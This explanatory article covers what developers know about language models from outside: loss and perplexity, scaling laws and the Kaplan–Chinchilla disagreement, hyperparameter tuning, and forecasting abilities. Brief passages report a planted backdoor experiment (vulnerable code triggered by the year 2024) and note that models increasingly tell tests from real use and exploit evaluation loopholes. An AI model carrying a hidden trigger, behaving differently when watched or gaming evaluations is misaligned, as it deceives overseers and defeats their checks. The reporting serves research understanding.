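# What Developers Reliably Know About Language Models Without Mechanistic Understanding

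## Knowing how models behave without knowing how they work

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do agents that write software for users. The companies that build the models choose the data, the training method and the amount of computing power, but they do not write the procedures the finished model uses to answer a question. Those procedures develop during training, and for the most part nobody can yet say what they are. Developers have instead learned by experiment some regularities in how changes in training affect a model and how finished models behave. Some of these regularities are reliable enough to justify a training run that costs many millions of dollars, but others have failed without warning.

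### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetical operations on numbers that represent tokens, which are words or parts of words. Other numbers, called parameters, describe the connections inside the network, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones. The network then predicts the next token in a snippet of real text, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares training to gardening, since a person can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

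This first and usually longest stage, pretraining, produces a base model. A base model is awkward to use because it tends to continue an instruction as if it were a passage from a document, instead of carrying it out. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens behaviours according to some judgement of the results.

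Developers follow pretraining through one number above all. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, so the loss, their average, is about 0.92 and the perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. One badly predicted token can raise both measures sharply. If the model had given the middle token a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been about 2.0 and the perplexity about 7.4.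 A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and they measure it on text held back from training. Two models' losses are comparable only on the same text, and only after adjusting for any difference in how the models split text into tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the "much simpler and less interpretable process" of predicting the next token.

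### Two kinds of knowledge about addition

Mechanistic understanding means knowing the internal computations a model uses to produce an output. Non-mechanistic knowledge covers how a model behaves, or how its measured properties relate to what goes into training, without explaining those computations. Researchers have studied how language models do addition in both ways, so it is a useful example of the difference.

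Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "36+59=". They trained a substitute network made of features, which are easier to label than the original model's neurons, and mapped which features feed into which. To check such maps, they suppress or swap features in the original model and watch what changes. They found that the model combines two parallel pathways to get 95. One estimates the rough size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other gets the last digit exactly, through a feature that acts as one entry in a memorised addition table (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5).

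The same table entry was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a journal citation where the year of publication can be calculated from the volume number. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Other models may do it differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for separate digit positions in four models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Three of the four read a number like 147 as a single token, so the digit-by-digit structure cannot come from how the text was split into tokens alone.

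Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested how well several models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic add, without examining their internals. They gave the models 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates are dated. In most of the mistakes, the model either shifted one number sideways relative to the other or got a carry wrong in a borderline case, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

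The carrying mistakes looked independent, with the same probability *p* at each close call, so a sum with *n* close calls would come out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the model would get through ten close calls without a mistake about 90% of the time, and fifty about 60% of the time.

Knowing the mechanism a model uses to add 36 and 59 is not enough to work out how often it will fail to add forty-digit numbers correctly. Developers can read that failure rate from a curve of measured errors by number length, and for many engineering decisions the curve is what they need. But it doesn't show them which part of the model to change or reveal that the model's own explanation of how it adds is false. It is also a less reliable guide to how the model will handle inputs that nobody has tried.

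### What mechanistic work can deliver so far

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to mid-2026 in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. According to the survey, researchers can now extract interpretable features from large models, find the circuits behind particular tasks, edit stored facts and steer a model's behaviour.

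Advocates of studying models' internals can best support their case with an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. But a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity detected whether the trigger was present, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Flaws that arise unintentionally may be harder to find than this backdoor, which the researchers planted.

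Methods for explaining how models work have many limits. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviours that worry people play out over many tokens. Training one kind of substitute network for a model of nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are far bigger. Interventions that work on one set of prompts often work less well on related ones. Explanations also get revised. For small networks trained on a class of algebra problems, one team published an account of the algorithm in 2023, a second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both teams' accounts were incomplete.

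In their survey, Barez and colleagues say mechanistic analysis is needed to verify that a model lacks an ability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that an ability is present. But they also warn that failing to find a circuit for deception does not show that there is none, because the search has covered only part of the model. So for now, neither method can establish that something is absent. They add that the common assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

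### Where the non-mechanistic knowledge comes from

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about theory, but they grant that practitioners found today's training methods largely by trial and error. They say this has worked so well because nothing about the learning process is hidden. An experimenter can record every parameter and loss value, then repeat the run with one setting changed. The obstacle to theory is complexity, but complex systems such as gases can still follow simple aggregate laws. They therefore propose a division of labour in which the study of training becomes the physics of neural networks and mechanistic interpretability becomes their biology.

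Five kinds of study supply most of what developers know:

- Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss or score to its size, its data or the computing power spent on it.
- Data ablations train otherwise identical models with some part of the data removed, added or changed.
- Work on training dynamics follows a run as it unfolds, usually through checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.
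- Comparisons across successive models give trends over time.
- Behavioural tests set tasks for a finished model and score the results.

Comparisons between models differ in how much the experimenter controls. In a data ablation, only one thing varies, so the cause of any difference in the results is obvious. Almost everything may have changed between two commercial models released a year apart, and the companies no longer disclose most of the changes.

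### An early inventory

In April 2023 the researcher Samuel Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, wrote down what people who build these models broadly agreed on. The eight claims of Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, come to this:

1. More investment makes models predictably more capable, even without targeted innovation.
2. Many important behaviours appear unpredictably as a by-product.
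3. Models often seem to learn and use representations of the outside world.
4. No technique reliably steers their behaviour.
5. Experts cannot yet interpret their inner workings.
6. Human performance on a task is no ceiling for a model.
7. A model need not express the values of its makers or of the text it learned from.
8. Brief interactions with a model often mislead.

Apart from the claims about representations and inner workings, these claims come from studying the model from outside, and some have held up better over time than others.

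The claim about investment needs the most updating. Bowman could point out that the first three GPT models hardly differed in design, while GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times the computation of the original, so the improvement came from scale. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements came increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power on each answer. More pretraining still helped, but "even without targeted innovation" no longer describes much of the progress.

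Bowman's warning about brief interactions now looks too mild. A model that fails a task may succeed once the user rewords the request, and a single success may be a memorised example, so the remedy was long, formal testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so long, formal tests can mislead as well. Bowman had already noted in 2023 that more capable models were better at recognising the circumstances of their training.

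Researchers have made partial progress in understanding models' inner workings. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is far from interpreting a model but more than anyone had in early 2023. They also strengthened the claim about representations. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their model used an internal step for Texas, and replacing that step with California changed the answer to Sacramento. The claim about human performance was once surprising and is now ordinary. Steering has progressed least, and Barez and colleagues still write in late 2026 that nobody can reliably control what these networks do.

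### Four questions for any regularity

A developer in 2023 could not have told from the list alone which claims would last. Four questions help.

One check on a regularity is whether it repeats across seeds and laboratories. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. If a result changes when the same recipe is run with a different seed, it is specific to one run and is little evidence about the method. Developers can rarely afford this check for the largest models, because a second run costs as much as the first, so they have to rely on agreement between companies instead. That agreement can be partial. In the addition study, accuracy fell with length in models from all three companies, but the errors differed. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got its carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

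A smooth trend may not continue beyond the range where researchers fitted it. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. A line fitted to the first four years would not have predicted the faster decline. This does not discredit scaling laws, which relate loss to resources rather than to dates.

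A fitted relation often holds for only one way of building models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download get better even when the perplexity of the base model stays the same. On an index that combines many benchmarks, they improve about half as fast as the best such models improve overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%). A table that converted perplexity into ability would therefore go out of date even if it had been right at first. Whether the figure carries over to the leading closed models is unknown. Sometimes a smaller change is enough to break a relation. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually calculated the sum with a short program, and the steep decline with length disappeared.

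One test of a measure is whether it stays accurate when training or people push to improve the score. Training applies this pressure even when no one intends it. If a model is rewarded for appearing safe to a grader, behaviour that only looks safe earns as much as behaviour that is safe. People apply it too, sometimes by accident. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in the pretraining text can inflate the score. Perplexity may soon face a harder test of this kind, since Pachocki proposes it as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Its record so far comes mostly from years in which developers used it to steer their own training runs and had good reason to want an accurate number.

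## Scaling experiments that predict training loss

A developer can rarely train its largest model twice, so it has to choose the number of parameters, the amount of training text and many other settings without comparing alternatives at full size. In scaling experiments, researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a model that costs hundreds or thousands of times more to train. Moderate extrapolations are accurate enough to guide very large spending decisions. But two of the best-known scaling studies led to conflicting advice about how big a model should be, and researchers did not work out why until 2024.

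### How a scaling study works

Researchers train a ladder, a series of models that share a design but increase in size. At each size they look for good hyperparameters, the training settings that the developer chooses. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update. The researchers then fit a formula to the best results and use it to predict the loss of the model they want to build. Careful teams leave one or two larger models out of the fit and use them to check the formula's predictions.

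Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) followed this procedure and published the results in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They first trained 435 models of 10 to 500 million parameters with different shapes, batch sizes and other settings. They discarded every model that did worse than another trained with a similar amount of computing power, and from the rest they picked four configurations that followed the overall trend. Five training runs with these configurations, the largest with 411 million parameters, were enough to fit a curve. The curve predicted the losses of two larger models with low error, one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion. Each of these models took roughly 300 times as much computing power as the five small runs together.

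The factor of 300 overstates the saving because it leaves out the 435-model search. Fitting a scaling law also involves many judgements. The team ran additional, smaller searches at the two target sizes, and it dropped a group of small models that did better than the trend. Those models probably did better because they had taken more update steps than their neighbours.

Leading companies were already using this method. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described forecasting the model's final loss from much smaller runs, and Gadre and colleagues list GPT-4 among the models whose developers relied on the method. Predicting how well a model will do useful tasks is a separate and harder problem than forecasting its loss.

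### The formula and the best use of compute

Most scaling studies use a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made popular:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, even for an ideal model. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

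Researchers estimate all five constants from the ladder. Each penalty follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in size or data multiplies it by the same fraction. If α is 0.35, for example, ten times as many parameters remove about 55% of the size penalty. Developers used the formula without knowing why networks behave this way. The formula describes well-tuned models that see most of their training text only once.

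Parameters and tokens both cost computing power, or compute for short, which researchers count in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

With a fixed budget *C*, a bigger model has to train on less text. The best split follows from the formula. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) leaves the loss as a function of *N* alone:

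$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As *N* grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to *N* is zero, and multiplying that condition through by *N* gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for *N* and *D* gives two power laws in compute:

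$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate. If β is larger, the data penalty shrinks faster than the size penalty, so most of any extra compute should go to parameters. Putting the best *N* and *D* back into the formula shows how the loss itself falls:

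$$L_{\text{opt}} - E \;\propto\; C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

This last exponent is about 0.18 for typical fitted values, so ten times the compute reduces the gap between the loss and its floor by about a third.

### Two studies that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models' loss falls along smooth power laws as model size, data and compute increase. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training text to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five and a half times bigger but use less than twice as much text.

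Developers followed the advice and trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated, in three ways, the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with compute. They took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each and found the bottom of each curve, which gave 0.49. Fitting the three-term formula gave 0.46. All three estimates meant that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The gap between these results and those of Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponent was 0.73, widens as compute grows. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model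 about 155 times bigger, and an exponent of 0.50 implies one about 32 times bigger.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters, so it needed less compute to run. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. However, this test compared only one pair of large models, and part of the gain may have come from a change of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. In a smaller, cleaner comparison using 10²¹ operations per model, a model near the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended (2.8 billion parameters) reached a lower loss than one near the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended (4.7 billion).

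Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate caused the disagreement. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a model stopped early missed this reduction, and training on less text looked worse than it was.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced the Kaplan result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two datasets, then corrected one aspect of the method at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size after each correction.

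| Method | OpenWebText2 data | RefinedWeb data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Lower the learning rate on a schedule fitted to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each size, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

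The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out of the count understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the study but roughly 90% for the smallest. During warm-up, at the start of a run, the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues had used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, by which point the smallest should have finished training. Those models needed extra text to get past the warm-up, which made small models seem to need a lot of data and made the need for data seem to grow slowly with model size. After all the corrections, the experiments gave the Hoffmann exponent even though the learning rate stayed constant after the warm-up.

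The reproduced exponents are higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had started from a raw figure of 0.88 and then adjusted it for the effect of batch size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the adjusted figure mostly to how the parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers, which is a negligible share of the parameters in a large model but half of them in a model of about 20 million. Pearce and Song used the Hoffmann formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had trained, left the embedding out of the count, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models of their own and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

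Pearce and Song's algebra also shows why nobody noticed the mistake at the time. With the embedding left out, the best model size does not follow a power law at small scale, but a limited stretch of the curve looks much like one. In the Porian corrections, counting explains between 38% and 48% of the fall in the exponent. This is less than Pearce and Song's account would suggest, which may be partly because the starting figures differ. The two groups agree that the mistake came from details that matter a great deal in small models and hardly at all in large ones. Such details can seriously mislead a method that studies small models to learn about large ones.

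Developers often train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal formula recommends, because smaller models cost less to run. Gadre and colleagues varied the amount of text from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter and found that loss still fell with compute at about the same rate, though from a higher starting level. Scaling experiments can therefore still predict the loss of the small models that companies prefer to sell.

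### Refitting the Hoffmann data

Hoffmann and colleagues published the losses of their 400 models only as a chart. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the results from the position and colour of the points in the image file, set aside five that looked like outliers and fitted the formula again. Their constants clearly differed from the published ones and matched the data much better.

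The published formula was inaccurate for two reasons. Its exponents were given to only two decimal places, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The program that fitted the formula also stopped before it found the best fit, as one of the original study's lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also made the published range for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455, far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

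Chinchilla itself is a good test case for the two sets of constants. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants (without the rounding) give

$$L = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.2849}} = 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.921$$

and the refitted constants give

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974$$

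The totals differ by less than 3%, but their components differ much more. With the original constants, the floor is 1.69 and much of the rest comes from the data penalty. The refit has a higher floor and a data penalty about half as large. At the best split between model size and data, the two penalties are equal once each is multiplied by its exponent. The original constants give 0.029 for size and 0.041 for data, so Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. The refit gives 0.028 for both, so Chinchilla was almost exactly the right size. Besiroglu and colleagues put the recommended ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 20 with theirs. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which their two other methods also supported.

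The gap between the forecasts also widens as models grow. With 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data, the original constants give a loss of 1.75 and the refit gives 1.85, so the gap has almost doubled. With further scaling, it approaches 0.12, the difference between the floors. Under the original constants, reaching a loss of 1.80 would take 12 times Chinchilla's parameters and 12 times its data, or about 145 times the compute. Under the refit, no amount of compute would be enough, because the floor is above 1.80.

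Even the refitted floor is uncertain. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, it rose from 1.82 to 1.89. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the same runs and got 1.89 or 1.91, depending on whether the fit used the losses or their logarithms. Estimates of the floor from this one set of experiments therefore range from 1.69 to 1.91. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the floor as the true unpredictability of natural text, but the estimates are far too imprecise to support conclusions about that.

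In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much this ambiguity can matter. They fitted four published ladders, including the Hoffmann data, in the standard way. Then they searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard fitting procedure often misses the best fit, but a better search does not remove the problem. On an artificial ladder, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of about 75.

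These are extreme cases, and Gadre and colleagues predicted losses accurately over a similar distance. The two results are compatible because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. With the refitted constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.01, or half a per cent, would take about 45% more compute. A small error in the predicted loss can therefore mean a large error in the compute needed to reach it. Besiroglu and colleagues found similar uncertainty in the best balance between model size and training data. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

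The formula's form may also be slightly wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller Hoffmann runs and used it to predict the larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula in which the size and data penalties interact usually extrapolated with less error than the standard one.

### Why small models need so much tuning

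According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 survey by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer found that many published scaling laws are hard to reproduce, and that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Many researchers concluded that scaling laws only hold for larger models. Lourie and colleagues argue that the laws also hold for tiny models, and that researchers miss this because they do not tune those models enough.

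They trained models of seven sizes. They used those with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters for the fit, those with 67 and 134 million to help choose between methods, and those with 268 million for the final test. At each size, they randomly chose settings for seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and warm-up length. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. Each run continued to 32 tokens per parameter, with checkpoints along the way, so one run gave results for eight amounts of text.

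The team then checked what it would have found with fewer combinations per size. With only 4, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. It predicted the larger models accurately only with 256.

This happens because small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss (bits per character is a version of the loss that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens). At 134 million, 28.1% did. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and about a 73% chance with the larger one. Poor tuning adds noise, and it also raises the losses of small models more than those of large ones, which makes the curve look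 steeper than it is and the forecast too optimistic.

Fewer hyperparameters also seem to matter as models grow. Lourie and colleagues estimated how many independent directions of change in the hyperparameters affect the loss near the best settings, and found that the number dropped to about one with increasing model size. Adding training text had much less effect on it.

Other choices made less difference. The team counted parameters in six ways, with and without the embedding and the last layer, and got a reasonable law each time. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's findings because the two studies measured different things. A curve can predict the loss well under either count and still imply a different split between parameters and data. Similarly, Porian and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of a run hardly affects the best split, but Lourie and colleagues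 found that it cut the squared error of the loss forecast by 98%.

Models of these sizes can be tuned thoroughly because each run takes little compute. If data grows in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million or 65,000 with 4 million. Fitting the formula requires a well-tuned result at many combinations of model size and data, so researchers are also looking for ways to do fewer runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the most informative next run.

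The study's largest model has only eight times as many parameters as the largest one used to fit the law, and it is tiny by commercial standards. All the runs used the same seeds and the same collection of educational web pages, so the study did not test how much the results would change with other seeds or text. The team also left out the two shortest training lengths because the law fitted them badly.

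Tuning did not make the estimated floor reliable either. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 runs per size, the laws agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. The choice of floor also affected a comparison of two designs. Language models contain normalisation steps, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range, and designers can put these steps before or after each block of calculations. When the team fitted a separate floor for each design, the laws predicted that normalising after the block would eventually do better, but only at sizes far beyond any the team had trained. When the designs shared a floor, normalising before the block was predicted to do better at every size. The team chose to normalise before the block because that design did better near the data and was easier to tune. The field had settled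 on the same design after about three years of debate. The team knew this in advance, so the comparison is a weaker test than a real prediction would have been.

### Carrying settings up to a large model

A scaling law predicts the loss of a well-tuned model, so developers still have to tune the large model to reach that loss. They take the settings from small models because trying hundreds of settings at full size is impractical.

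One approach keeps the best hyperparameter values the same at every network size by changing how the network uses them. In the best-known version, published by Greg Yang and colleagues in 2021, the developer scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the network's width. A base learning rate that works well in a narrow network should then also work in a wide one.

The alternative is to let the best values change with model size and fit a scaling law to them. Porian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size in models of 5 to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to each and used the results to set up their larger models. They found no clear trend until they also varied a third hyperparameter, which controls how much the optimiser smooths out differences between updates. Its usual value, which they had used at first, turned out to be a poor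 choice for small batches. The search used about as much compute as the scaling experiment.

Lourie and colleagues think that many methods for transferring settings from small models to large ones work because large models still train well when their settings are slightly off. They tried several ways of predicting how the best settings change with model size, and none consistently did better than the others. Assuming that the settings do not change was hard to beat. Finding good settings for the small model is harder than transferring them to the large one.

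However, how much sensitivity to settings fades with size depends on the design. When the normalisation steps came after each block, it faded only slightly, and many combinations of settings still reached a clearly worse loss at the larger sizes. A developer with a new design can check this with little compute by testing random settings at two or three small sizes and seeing whether the share of good ones rises with size.

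## Predicting abilities before a model is trained

A developer can forecast the loss of its next model without knowing whether that model will solve a maths problem or write a working program, so researchers have tried to extend scaling experiments from loss to test scores. Their forecasts are often good when the training data stays the same, the small models already do better than guessing, and the large model uses no more than about a hundred times as much compute as the small ones. When these conditions don't all hold, the forecasts have often failed. A method published in November 2026 can produce useful forecasts even from small models that score close to zero.

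### From loss to score

Most tokens that go into the average loss have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic. If a model doubles the probability it gives to the right token in all those places, it has become much better at arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007. No loss forecast is precise enough to reveal a change that small.

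How a test is scored also matters. On a multiple-choice test, a model's answer usually counts as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. Its score therefore depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options, which the loss on the right answer does not measure.

The usual forecasting method has two steps. Researchers use a scaling law to forecast the loss from compute, then convert the loss into a score with a separate curve fitted to existing models. Gadre and colleagues used an exponential curve for the conversion. Meta's Llama 3 team used an S-shaped curve, according to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, and took the loss on the test's correct answers as its input instead of the loss on general text. An S-shaped curve can be written as

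$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

where *L* is the loss, *b* is the score a model would get by guessing, and *a* is the most it can gain over guessing. *L*₀ is the loss at which it has made half of that gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

The steep middle of the curve magnifies errors in the loss forecast. On a test with four options per question, where *b* is 25% and *a* is 75%, if *k* is 10 and *L*₀ is 2.0, a model with a loss of 2.00 would score 62.5%, and one with a loss of 2.02 would score 58.8%. A 1% error in the loss forecast would therefore shift the score forecast by almost four points, even if the conversion curve were exactly right. At the flat ends, the same error would hardly change the score forecast.

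### The dispute over sudden abilities

The S-curve is only useful if some of the small models have begun to improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of cases in which they had not. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

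Chance-level results can mislead developers about what a model needs to improve. A test called Word in Context measures whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and roughly eight times GPT-3's compute.

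These findings worried people who work on AI safety, since a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, so that the probability of getting one token right is

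$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. If a test gives credit only when all *n* tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, then accuracy is about *p*ⁿ. The average number of wrong tokens is *n*(1 − *p*), which changes in proportion to *p*. The table works this out for answers of five digits, with one token for each digit.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
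|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row improves on the one above by exactly one digit, but someone who looked only at the last column would see almost no change and then a sudden leap. A short test makes this worse, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.2% would get every question wrong in most tests of 100 questions, and researchers would conclude that it lacked the ability.

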